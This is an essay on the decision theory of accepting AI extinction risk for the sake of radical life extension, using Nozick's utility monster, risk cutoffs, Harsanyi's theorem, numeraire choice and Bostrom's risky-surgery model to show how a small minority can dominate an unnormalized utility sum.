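# Radical life extension and the utility monster problem in deciding how much AI risk to accept

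## Longer life, AI risk and the utility monster

Radical life extension is medicine that would let people live in good health for centuries or indefinitely. No such medicine exists. Several heads of AI companies expect advanced AI to bring it closer, while many researchers, some of them at the same companies, think advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Deciding how fast to build AI therefore means weighing the chance of much longer lives against the risk of human extinction. People disagree widely about how to weigh the two. If a society tries to settle the question by adding up how much each person stands to gain or lose, a few people who put an enormous value on longer life might outweigh everybody else. This is an example of the utility monster problem, named after a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick.

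Ana and Ben are two invented people, both about forty. Developers can either launch a very powerful AI system or hold off for good. If they launch it and it works, Ana and Ben can both live in good health for as long as they like. If it goes wrong, everyone dies that year. If the developers hold off, Ana and Ben can each expect roughly another forty years. Ana would agree to the launch only if the chance of disaster were 1% or less, because she likes her life and cares about the people who would come after her. Ben would agree at anything up to 99%, because forty more years seem to him close to nothing compared with a life with no fixed end. They may still agree on every fact about AI, including how dangerous it is.

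### The risk cutoff

A person's risk cutoff is the highest probability of AI killing everyone that the person would accept for the benefits of success. Ana's is 1% and Ben's is 99%. A society also has a risk cutoff once it adopts a rule for turning its members' views into a decision.

In February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gave an informal version of the idea in *Should GPT exist?* He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he put his own at perhaps 0.02. The benefit here is knowledge rather than longer life, but the tradeoff has the same form.

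In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that 0.02 was a risk he would accept, not his estimate of the actual risk, as some readers had thought. He also put at around 2% the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing with extreme caution. A commenter under the first post had argued that nobody could reasonably put the danger below about 0.3, so a cutoff of 0.02 was a reason to oppose the technology.

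Evidence about AI systems can narrow a disagreement over the danger, but it cannot show Ana that her cutoff is too low. When Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk "to an acceptable level". That November he told an audience in Toronto that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Ana and Ben could both believe his forecast and still disagree about what level is acceptable.

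Real people have a similar disagreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finds even high probabilities of catastrophe often worth accepting for people now alive. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he writes that the average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would find the suggestion absurd. This is his guess, unsupported by a survey, and at least one of his readers replied that 1% was perfectly acceptable and 20% worth serious thought.

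### Why AI is tied to longer life

AI could extend lives by speeding up medical research. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If AI systems became better than the best human scientists at designing experiments, running them and choosing the next ones, cures that might otherwise take a century could arrive within years. Ageing would be an obvious target, since it raises the risk of most fatal diseases.

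AI leaders have made the promise in increasingly direct terms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on American television in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). By November he was telling investors, in a video for Anthropic's public share sale, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026). The same month Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "death becoming a choice" (TechSpot, *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*, 2026).

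These speakers have AI to sell, and Amodei also had shares to sell. Medical experts replied to him that AI could do a great deal against cancer and Alzheimer's, but that clinical trials alone take too long for complete cures to arrive within ten years. Most of the promises concern disease, and curing every disease would not by itself stop ageing. Even a person who had stopped ageing could die in an accident, so the best medical outcome is a very long life rather than an endless one.

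Longevity advocates had such hopes well before the AI companies did. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports that Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, learned in medical school that Greenland sharks can live for five centuries and wondered why people could not. After a fellow advocate proposed a longevity prize to him in 2007, he asked more than fifty billionaires to fund it, but none seemed to believe that anyone could reverse ageing. By 2025 he was advising people to avoid dying "from something stupid" before 2030. After that, he expected AI and other technologies to bring "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year.

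People who want to live much longer do not always trust AI. Bryan Johnson, the millionaire who leads the "Don't Die" movement, has named AI as one of the technologies that could make every condition curable. But in an interview with Mills (2026), published as *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*, he said he would never trust his health to an AI.

The most committed advocates of life extension deny that a person can ever have lived long enough. Jessica Hamzelou's 2026 article *Meet the Vitalists* describes a movement that the entrepreneurs Adam Gries and Nathan Cheng launched in 2023. Its declaration calls death "humanity's core problem" and commits supporters to work towards "unlimited healthy human lifespan". Patri Friedman, an investor who shares the movement's outlook but does not call himself a Vitalist, found it "mind-bogglingly strange" to be asked for a target age, because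 he saw naming one as asking to be murdered on that date. Vice's *The Death of Death* quotes James Strole of the Coalition for Radical Life Extension as saying "it's endless" about how long his group's members intend to live. Few people are this committed. Gries speaks of tens of thousands of Vitalists, and Cheng once estimated that five to ten thousand of them could sway the politics of a small American state if they all moved there.

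Someone can refuse to name a target age without putting unlimited value on life. They might want another year at every age yet value each further century less than the one before, so that the total value never passes some ceiling. The advocates' remarks fit this view, but they also fit the view that the total keeps rising past any limit.

### What a utility number records

To compare Ana with Ben, an economist would try to turn their attitudes into numbers. Utility here means a number for how much a person values an outcome, fitted to the gambles that person would accept. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the method in the 1940s. They proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the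 outcomes' numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability.

The risk cutoffs are enough to do this for Ana and Ben. We can assign extinction a utility of 0 and successful AI a utility of 1. At her cutoff, Ana is indifferent between her ordinary life and a gamble with a 99% chance of success and a 1% chance of extinction, so her ordinary life has the same utility as the gamble, which is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. The same calculation gives Ben's ordinary life a utility of 0.01.

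However, their choices don't determine the zero or the unit of a utility scale, so starting from 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If all of Ben's utilities are multiplied by 100, extinction is still 0, ordinary life becomes 1 and success becomes 100. He remains indifferent at exactly 99% risk, because a 1% chance of 100 is worth 1. Adding 50 to each of his numbers wouldn't change his choices either. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

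For one person this freedom is harmless. It stops being harmless when someone adds two people's numbers together. Suppose the real risk of extinction is 60%, which is far too high for Ana and comfortably low for Ben:

| | Ordinary life (hold off) | Successful AI | Launch at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.99 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Ben, with success set at 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Ben, with success set at 100 | 1 | 100 | 40 |

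With Ben's smaller numbers, holding off scores 1.00 in total and launching scores 0.80, so the sum favours holding off. With his larger numbers, holding off scores 1.99 and launching scores 40.40, so the sum favours launching. Ana's and Ben's preferences are the same in both cases; only the exchange rate between their units differs, and neither Ana's choices nor Ben's determine it. The larger numbers come from a natural choice of scale, with death at 0 and the life a person already expects at 1. An unnormalized sum adds people's utilities as given, without first putting them on a common scale, so it uses whatever exchange rate the numbers imply.

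### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi got part of the way to fixing the exchange rate using only the theory of rational choice. He assumed that every individual maximizes expected utility, that society does so too when it ranks gambles, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. From this he proved that society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. A society that multiplied its members' utilities together, for instance, or considered only the lowest one, would violate at least one of these assumptions.

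Harsanyi's premises leave the weights open even after someone has picked a particular utility function for each person, as Börgers and Choo (2017) explain in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. The weights can even be negative, unless one strengthens the unanimity condition to also require that society prefer whatever everyone prefers. A society could give almost no weight to a person whose preferences it regarded as bad taste, or extra weight to a person whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, to protect minorities. The theorem permits both, and it is easy to imagine a society treating Ben either way.

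Weighting Ben a hundred times as heavily as Ana has the same effect as multiplying his utilities by 100, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the units are fixed. Börgers and Choo define the missing exchange rate without units of utility. It is the amount of probability a planner would be willing to shift from Ana's best outcome to her worst in return for shifting a small amount of probability from Ben's worst outcome to his best. Any planner who satisfies a suitable unanimity condition reveals such a rate, provided that the available options can change one person's prospects without changing the other's. The launch decision alone offers no such option, since extinction would kill both Ana and Ben. The rate has to come from somewhere else, and economists have proposed several methods of rescaling utilities to provide it.

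Some critics also dispute what the sum adds up. They deny that Harsanyi's theorem is about utilitarianism at all, because his utilities only represent preferences between gambles. Ben's 100 represents which bets he would take, which doesn't by itself show that success would make him a hundred times better off.

### Nozick's monster

Classical utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued against it by imagining utility monsters, beings who gain "enormously greater sums of utility" from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If an apple gives an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and the monster a hundred, giving the apple to the monster produces the larger total. If the monster's pleasure from each additional good never falls below what others would get, it should receive everything,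 and everyone else should go without. Maximizing the total can therefore require sacrificing everyone but one, even though utilitarianism seems egalitarian in counting each unit of pleasure equally no matter whose it is.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought the utility monster example misleading. For a single being's well-being to outweigh that of a whole population, its life would have to be millions of times better than the best human life. Parfit doubted that anyone can really imagine such a life, which is a reason to distrust strong reactions to the example. A different moral rule does not necessarily avoid the problem. A society that always helped its worst-off member first could devote its resources to one person who barely benefited and stayed miserable.

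Ben is much easier to imagine than the being Parfit found inconceivable, because we only need to know which gambles he would take, not what his bliss would feel like. That also makes him easier to challenge, since a readiness to gamble is weaker evidence of a huge benefit than Nozick's stipulation was. Another difference from the monster is that Ben would put Ana's safety at risk rather than take her apples. If the gamble pays off, she gets the longer life too, but she does not think it is worth the risk, and she cannot decline. A surgical patient accepts the risk of an operation for himself, whereas a launch that suits Ben exposes Ana to the risk as well.

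Does valuing longer life without limit make real people into utility monsters? If it does, is the fault in what they value or in the method chosen to add it up?

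## How a small minority can decide the sum

A person's risk cutoff cannot exceed 100%, but the number representing that person in an unnormalized sum has no maximum. Someone who would accept a 99.99% risk of extinction behaves almost exactly like someone who would accept 99%, yet can count for a hundred times as much in the sum. As a result, one person in a hundred can decide the outcome for everybody.

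### From gain ratio to risk cutoff

Give death a utility of 0, and give the life a person expects without AI a utility of 1. The person's gain ratio, V, is the utility of life after successful AI on this scale. In other words, it is how many times better they rate that life than the one they already expect. If developers launch a system with probability p of killing everyone, the person gets V with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, so the launch has an expected utility of (1 − p)V. Holding off has a utility of 1. The person accepts the launch if

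(1 − p)V > 1, or equivalently p < 1 − 1/V.

The risk cutoff is therefore 1 − 1/V. Ben's cutoff of 99% corresponds to a V of 100, and Ana's cutoff of 1% to a V of about 1.01.

Bostrom's simplest calculation is an instance of this formula. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the gap between world life expectancy and the median age. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40, V is 35 and the cutoff is 1 − 1/35, or 97%. If each of those years were also twice as good as a year now, V would be 70 and the cutoff 98.6%. Even 20 extra years of unchanged quality would make V 1.5 and the cutoff 33%.

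For a society, we add everyone's utilities. Holding off scores 1 per person. Launching scores (1 − p) times the total of all the gain ratios. Dividing both by the number of people gives a social cutoff of

1 − 1/(average V).

The society behaves like a single person whose gain ratio is the average of its members' ratios, so a few very large ratios can pull the average far above most members' ratios. The formula assumes that the only choice is to launch now or never, and that everyone agrees on p.

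### One person in a hundred

Suppose, as an illustration, that 99% of a population have a V of 1.05 and the other 1% have a V of 10,000. Each person in the majority would accept a risk of up to 4.8%, and each person in the minority would accept up to 99.99%. The average V is 0.99 × 1.05 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 101, so the social cutoff is 1 − 1/101, or about 99%.

For example, if a hundred people face a launch with a 98% chance of killing them all, expected utility falls from 1 to 0.021 for 99 of them, a combined loss of about 97. For the remaining person it rises from 1 to 200, a gain of 199. The sum therefore favours the launch, although 99 of the 100 would vote against it.

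The minority's gain ratio can have a large effect even when it is far below 10,000. If the 1% value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years, as in Bostrom's calculation, the average V is 1.39 and the social cutoff is 28%, almost six times what the other 99% would accept. The table shows the cutoff for several gain ratios in between.

| V of the 1% | Their own cutoff | Social cutoff |
|---|---|---|
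| 35 | 97.1% | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

The middle column hardly changes, while the right-hand column more than triples. Bostrom observes a similar levelling off in his model, where making life after AI 1,000 or 10,000 times better strengthens the case for an immediate launch only slightly more than a more modest improvement does. This holds for a population of similar people, but in a mixed population the larger multiples matter a great deal because they determine how far the minority's view outweighs everyone else's.

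This is a bad property for a decision rule, since nobody could reliably tell a planner whether their cutoff was 99% or 99.99%. People with strong views would also have a reason to exaggerate. According to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), a paper on dividing goods fairly, one reason to put utilities on a common scale first is that otherwise a person who reports extremely high utilities can overshadow the others. Exaggerating would be especially easy for Ben. He could multiply his influence by a hundred by moving his stated cutoff from 99% to 99.99%, and he would almost never face a choice that exposed the difference.

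The minority can also be much smaller than 1%. Its effect depends on its share of the population multiplied by its gain ratio, so one person in 10,000 with a V of 10,000 has about as much effect as one in 100 with a V of 100. Either would push the social cutoff to about 50%. In a world of eight billion people, a single person with a V of eight billion, who would be very close to Nozick's monster, could do the same.

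### An ordinary life as the common unit

All of these results depend on giving every person's ordinary life a utility of 1. If everyone has about 40 years left, this amounts to measuring everyone's gain in a common unit, a year of ordinary life.

Economists call the common unit in a cost-benefit analysis the numeraire. Brekke (1997), in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis*, pointed out that the less a person values the numeraire, the more units their gain is worth, and the more their interests weigh in the total. A calculation in dollars therefore tends to favour people to whom a dollar means little. In the launch decision the unit is an ordinary life of 40 more years, which Ben values so little that his gain is worth a hundred of them. If the unit were life after successful AI instead, the same 99-to-1 population would have a cutoff of about 6%.

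Hammitt (2020), in *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis*, shows that switching the unit of measurement from dollars to years of life can reverse a decision, even when nobody holds unusual values. He imagines two groups of equal size, one willing to pay more than the other for a year of life, perhaps because its members are richer. To put round numbers on his example, suppose the poorer group would pay $50,000 for a year and the richer group $200,000. Policy A gives each poorer person three more years, policy B gives each richer person two, and either policy costs each person in both groups $100,000. In dollars, policy A loses $50,000 for each pair of people, one from each group, while policy B gains $200,000. If we keep everyone's preferences the same but convert the costs into years of life at each group's own rate, policy A gains half a year per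 pair and policy B loses half a year.

There is nevertheless a serious argument for using ordinary life as the unit. In *Conducting Cost Benefit Analysis in Expected Utility Units Using Revealed Social Preferences* (2023), the health economist David Canning proposes this scale for public policy, with death at 0 and a person's present situation at 1. A planner asks what risk of death p a person would accept in return for some improvement, and gives the improved situation a utility of 1/(1 − p), which is the cutoff formula rearranged. Canning does not claim to be measuring pleasure. He regards the choice of scale as an ethical decision, and would rather infer it from what governments do than from first principles. American transport and environmental agencies treat a small risk of death as equally bad whoever bears it. He argues that a government that doesn't mind which citizen bears a risk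 must be giving equal weight to the gap between each citizen's present life and death.

The launch decision is very different from the cases that support this inference. The agencies deal with small risks to people leading ordinary lives, so their practice is poor evidence that they would let one citizen's readiness to gamble count 10,000 times as much as another citizen's life. Canning extends the inference from small risks to large gains by assuming that the government has consistent preferences over every possible gamble, and he concedes that real governments may not. He raises Nozick's monster as an objection to measuring pleasure, and a version of it as an objection to weights based on the smallest differences people can notice. But his own scale has no upper limit, so anyone who would accept a 99.99% risk of death for some outcome gives that outcome a utility of 10,000.

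The sum also depends on whether it gives equal weight to each person's remaining life or to each year. According to Canning, American policy counts lives equally, while British policy counts healthy years equally. Suppose an older person has 10 years left and a younger person has 50, both could have 1,400 years after a successful launch, and both value every year the same. If their remaining lives count equally, their gain ratios are 140 and 28, so each of the older person's future years weighs five times as much as each of the younger person's. If years count equally, their future years weigh the same.

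Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024), in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, think the appeal of counting years equally is misleading. The appeal comes from the sense that everyone has the same claim to health and a long life. But a sum of years ignores who gets them, so 1,000 more years for one person count as much as 10 more years for each of a hundred people. Anyone who believes in equal claims to a long life should object to that. Fleurbaey and Hammitt also point out that an "unweighted" sum is a sum with equal weights in the chosen unit.

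Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, replied to Brekke that a properly conducted analysis gives the same result in any unit, because a planner who changes the unit can change the weights to compensate. But the right weights depend on how much an extra dollar is worth to society in different people's hands, and Johansson agrees that nobody can observe this. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals*, similarly concludes that people must choose weights by judgment. In an earlier paper, *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?*, Brekke (1993) found money and units of environmental quality equally natural, so he declined to call the usual choice of money biased. Likewise, without an ethical judgment about the unit, we cannot say whether a V of 10,000 overstates Ben's claim or states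 it correctly.

### Three meanings of "without bound"

A person who values longer life "without bound" might value it in proportion to its length, have unbounded utility, or regard an endless life as infinitely valuable. These attitudes have very different effects on the sum.

Proportional value means every year counts the same, however many came before it. If a person faces a constant death rate of m per year, their expected remaining life is 1/m years, which is finite as long as m is above zero. If quality of life stayed the same, a V of 10,000 would require an expected life of 400,000 years, which means a yearly death rate of 2.5 in a million, about 1/280 of the rate for healthy 20-year-olds today. Someone who values years in proportion and expects only better medicine therefore has a V much closer to 35 than to 10,000. Uncertainty about the death rate can change this. If they thought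 every rate between 0 and 0.07% was equally likely, their expected number of years would be infinite, because the rates closest to 0 would contribute so much.

Unbounded utility is finite for every lifespan but exceeds any given number if life is long enough. It can rise slowly, such as with the square root of lifespan. In that case, 1,400 years would be worth only 5.9 times as much as 40, for a cutoff of 83%, and reaching a V of 10,000 would take a life of four billion years. Utility can also rise faster than lifespan. If the value of each successive year grows at a rate of g per year, the expected value of the person's future, measured in present years, is about 1/(m − g), as long as g is smaller than the death rate m. With a death rate of 0.07%, growth of 0.06% a year raises the expected value from about 1,400 present years to 10,000. With growth of 0.07% or more, the expected value is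 infinite, because the years gain value at least as fast as the chance of living to see them shrinks.

The same condition appears in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of extinction risk in which population growth takes the place of growing value. In the model, humanity's total expected welfare is finite only if (1 − M)(1 + n) is less than 1, where M is the yearly chance of extinction and n is the yearly growth in population. An individual who expected life to keep getting better by only a tenth of a percent a year, and who never tired of the improvement, would place infinite expected value on their future without thinking any particular lifespan infinitely good.

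A person might also give successful AI an infinite value outright. This conflicts with the continuity axiom, one of the consistency conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern needed for their theorem. The axiom requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. The philosopher Alan Hájek explains the conflict in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*. Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. If salvation is infinitely valuable to you, no gamble between salvation and nothing is worth exactly one dollar, because any chance of salvation is worth more than a dollar and a zero chance is worth less.

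For the same reason, a person who puts infinite value on successful AI would accept any risk below 100%. They would give up 40 good years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. If we include their value in the sum, the average V becomes infinite and the social cutoff rises to 100% too, even if they are the only such person on Earth.

A planner could exclude them because they break the continuity axiom and so have no ordinary utility function to add, but this reason is not conclusive. Hájek has argued that rational preferences need not satisfy continuity. *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) develops a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that uses a number system containing infinite numbers.

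If people assign infinite value to a longer life, a launch with a 99% risk of extinction has the same expected value for them as a launch with a 1% risk, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity in the usual treatment. Some philosophers add a rule to choose whichever option gives the best chance of the infinite reward. This restores the preference for the safer launch, and could favour waiting if a later launch were possible. Others object that the rule is ad hoc. Real enthusiasts for longer life presumably do care whether the risk is 1% or 99%, so a very large finite value probably describes most of them better than an infinite one.

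### A minority with the opposite view

Other people might put an enormous value on humanity's survival. Suppose 1% of the population would each give up the rest of their own life to reduce the chance of human extinction by one part in 10,000. If they value their own ordinary life at 1, they value humanity's survival at 10,000. Suppose also that successful AI would add nothing to that value, so they accept no risk from AI. Another 1% still have a V of 10,000 for longer life, and the remaining 98% still have a V of 1.05.

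Holding off now has an average utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000, or 100.99. Success has an average utility of 0.98 × 1.05 + 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 10,000, or 201.03. The social cutoff is one minus the ratio of these, 1 − 100.99/201.03, which is about 50%. The two minorities set this cutoff, though it may look like a compromise. If the other 98% refused to accept any risk, it would still be about 50%.

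Either minority can shift the result by naming a larger number. If the second group rated humanity's survival at 100,000, the cutoff would fall to 9%, and at a million it would fall to 1%. Someone who considers all the generations that might follow us could easily arrive at a million. The group that wants longer life could raise its own number in response.

The second minority's influence also depends on where we put the zero. The calculation above measures a unit by what people would lose if they alone died. Suppose we instead set extinction at 0 and the world without AI at 1 for each person. Nothing changes for somebody who cares only about their own life, because their own death is as bad for them as extinction. But all of the second minority's concern for humanity would then have to fit between 0 and 1. Its members would count like anybody else with a V of 1, and the social cutoff would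 go back up to 99%.

A planner might leave such concerns out deliberately. To measure how outcomes affect people personally, Canning suggests asking them to rank the outcomes as if everyone else's situation stayed the same. He also sets aside the question of future lives. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist now, though he recognizes that some of those people have preferences about future generations. Leaving out concern for others may help avoid counting the same lives twice. But in this case it also gives full weight to what the first minority wants and almost none to what the second wants, and a planner would need a further argument to justify that difference.

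If both minorities regard what they want as infinitely valuable, the sum can't determine which option is better. Holding off has infinite total utility because humanity survives, but so does launching at any risk below 100%, and subtracting one infinity from the other has no defined result. A similar problem can arise for a single person. Bostrom notes that if we consider more exotic possibilities, a person's expected remaining lifespan may be infinite both with and without superintelligence, which would make the gain ratio infinity divided by infinity. The kind of infinite numbers Herzberg uses would allow a comparison, but only after someone had decided how many times larger one group's infinity was than the other's.

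## The case for counting the wish for longer life in full

The case for counting Ben's wish in full starts from the fact that if the developers hold off, he will die, probably in about forty years, and so will Ana. In 2025 the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book warning that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. Most people who have ever lived are already dead, and the rest of us will die within decades. On this view, holding off is unsafe because it leads to certain death for everyone now alive. Ben rejects it because he minds that outcome more than most people do, not because he is greedy.

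### Risky surgery

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger walks away unharmed. Bostrom thinks a patient with advanced heart disease is a better comparison. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of dying on any given day. An operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. A sensible patient would ask how much better those years would be, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

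His go/no-go model, the source of the 97% cutoff for 1,400 years against 40, puts numbers on the comparison. It scores launching now and never launching by how long people alive today can expect to live. The general version uses yearly death rates, m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch, and weights for the quality of a year of life, q₀ and q₁. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk is below

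1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

This is the earlier cutoff formula, with V equal to the ratio of quality-adjusted years. Bostrom works out six cases:

| Quality of a year after success | Cutoff if people can then expect 1,400 years | Cutoff if people can then expect 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The right-hand column covers a world in which medicine improves but ageing proves hard to treat. The cutoffs are still high, though the highest depend heavily on the quality of life after AI. The usual scale for quality-adjusted life years gives full health a weight of 1, so only people in poor health could find life after AI ten times as good on that scale. For a healthy person to do so, life after AI would have to be far better than full health is today.

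Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative. Most deaths among healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too. He adds that an AI that escaped human control might not kill everybody, so people might tolerate an even higher risk of losing control than of extinction. But the model assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the treatment, which is generous for medicine that does not exist.

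Even Bostrom does not recommend a 97% cutoff as policy. When a reader objected to the figure, he answered that it would be misleading to call it an acceptable risk. The model shows only that, on its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy when the risk is below 97%. It does not account for who gains and who loses, and it counts the thousandth year of life as much as the first, an assumption he changes in a later model. He also writes in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He told readers that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct, only as a possible part of a more complicated view.

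But Bostrom's remarks on distribution strengthen the case for accepting risk. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a launch, and the old and sick are also less able to wait for a safer one. Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a position called prioritarianism. A prioritarian would therefore accept more risk than someone who only added up years. Although people in poor countries are younger on average, Bostrom finds that they still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

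### Years lived and strength of preference

Nobody in the go/no-go model is a utility monster. If a person's welfare is the number of good years they live, Ana and Ben each have 40 years without AI and 1,400 with it, so each gains 1,360. Ben's enthusiasm does not increase his gain. Age changes the gain only slightly. A person with 10 years left would gain 1,390 years, and a person with 50 left would gain 1,350.

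If welfare is instead the satisfaction of preferences, and we measure preferences by the gambles people would accept, Ben's gain ratio is 100 and Ana's is about 1.01. They would receive the same years, but Ben's would count for far more. The charge that Ben is a utility monster depends on this second way of measuring welfare.

A defender of the launch could therefore answer the charge by counting years and ignoring how strongly people want them, but this would hardly change the social cutoff. In the population where 99% of people have a V of 1.05 and 1% have a V of 10,000, adding up preferences gives a cutoff of about 99%, and adding up years gives 97%. The enthusiasts no longer outweigh the majority when the planner counts years, but the majority is still overridden, now by a theory about what is good for them. The planner assumes that everybody's gain ratio is 35, including the 99% who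 would refuse any risk above 4.8%.

Some enthusiasts might also get more out of each additional year than other people would. Ben might fill the centuries with projects while Ana grew bored. A planner who counted good years should include this real difference in welfare, but it could not plausibly explain a V of 10,000. If 1,400 years account for a factor of 35, each year would have to be about 286 times as good as a year of Ben's present life. Most of a V that large must come from the strength of his preference.

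In the go/no-go model, Bostrom counts years of life weighted by quality. He later allows for the diminishing value of extra years, citing what most people prefer, but he applies a single formula to everyone, so an enthusiast still gets no additional weight. He also warns that people's stated wishes are an unreliable guide to their interests. People might favour an early launch because they want profit or glory, or a late one because they love a grandchild. They also hold different beliefs about AI and may tailor their answers to what sounds respectable. So Ben's 99% cutoff might reflect something other than how much he values a long life.

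Canning's scale, which sets death at 0 and present life at 1, measures preferences instead, so it does give enthusiasts extra weight. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) find it conceptually simple to create a mind whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. But they call superhumanly strong preferences "more problematic", because choices alone don't show how to convert one person's utilities into another's. Anyone who supports Ben because of the strength of his wish, rather than the years he would gain, needs a way to make that conversion.

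### Large benefits are still benefits

Suppose Ben really would benefit enormously. Utilitarians can reply to anyone who calls him a monster that a benefit does not become less important because it all goes to one person. If we would help a patient in terrible pain before one with a mild headache, we already let the size of a benefit influence whom we help, and it is hard to name a size at which this should stop.

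In *Negative Utility Monsters*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests that Nozick's example seems so damning because we fail to imagine what it describes. We are supposed to picture a being with unlimited capacity for happiness, but we actually picture a creature that is already fairly happy and could become somewhat happier. A utilitarian would agree that sacrificing everyone to that creature would be terrible, because total happiness would fall. We then wrongly take our reaction as evidence about the being Nozick meant.

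Chappell gives the monster a life of suffering so that we can imagine the case. The creature cannot be killed, lives for an extremely long time and is in constant agony. There is also a pile of unowned resources, and any portion that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the creature a year of torture. Chappell thinks it very plausible that the creature should get the whole pile. If he is right, one individual's interests can sometimes outweigh everyone else's combined, so Nozick's example cannot refute utilitarianism merely by showing that it allows this.

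Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. His doubt concerns how good a life can be at each moment, and a greater quantity of life is easier to imagine. Shulman and Bostrom note that Parfit himself thought population size could produce similar results, since there is no conceptual limit to the number of people. They apply the same reasoning to conscious machines. A digital mind that ran thousands of times faster than a human brain could experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year, each no better than a good human year. Humans could likewise gain more through longer lives, and the increase is easy to imagine because 1,400 years is only 35 times the 40 that Ben expects now.

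Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries", meaning that they are "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They consider "utility monster" a pejorative and potentially offensive name for someone with unusually great needs or an unusually good life. They also argue that the problem remains even if we reject utilitarianism. Anyone who thinks a government should give more help to those who need it more, or who would benefit more, could find that super-beneficiaries had the strongest claim. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring these beings' interests might be a moral catastrophe, but that a naive attempt to respect those interests could be disastrous for humanity.

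One route they describe is reproduction, since digital minds could be copied so cheaply that they would soon outnumber humans. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that this confuses one individual outweighing others with many individuals together outweighing them. The same distinction applies to the launch. Bostrom's 97% comes from eight billion people each gaining a moderate multiple of their present life, which is how utilitarian sums usually work, while the 99% cutoff in the mixed population comes from the gains of one person in a hundred. Someone could accept the first kind of result and reject the second.

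These replies support Ben less than they seem to. If human beings cannot imagine a benefit thousands of times as great as an ordinary life, then neither can Ben, and the fact that he would gamble for it is poor evidence that he would receive it. If the benefit is extra years of life, people can imagine it, but Ana would receive the same years. Chappell himself denies that adding good years could produce a positive utility monster, because he thinks a hundred more good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty.

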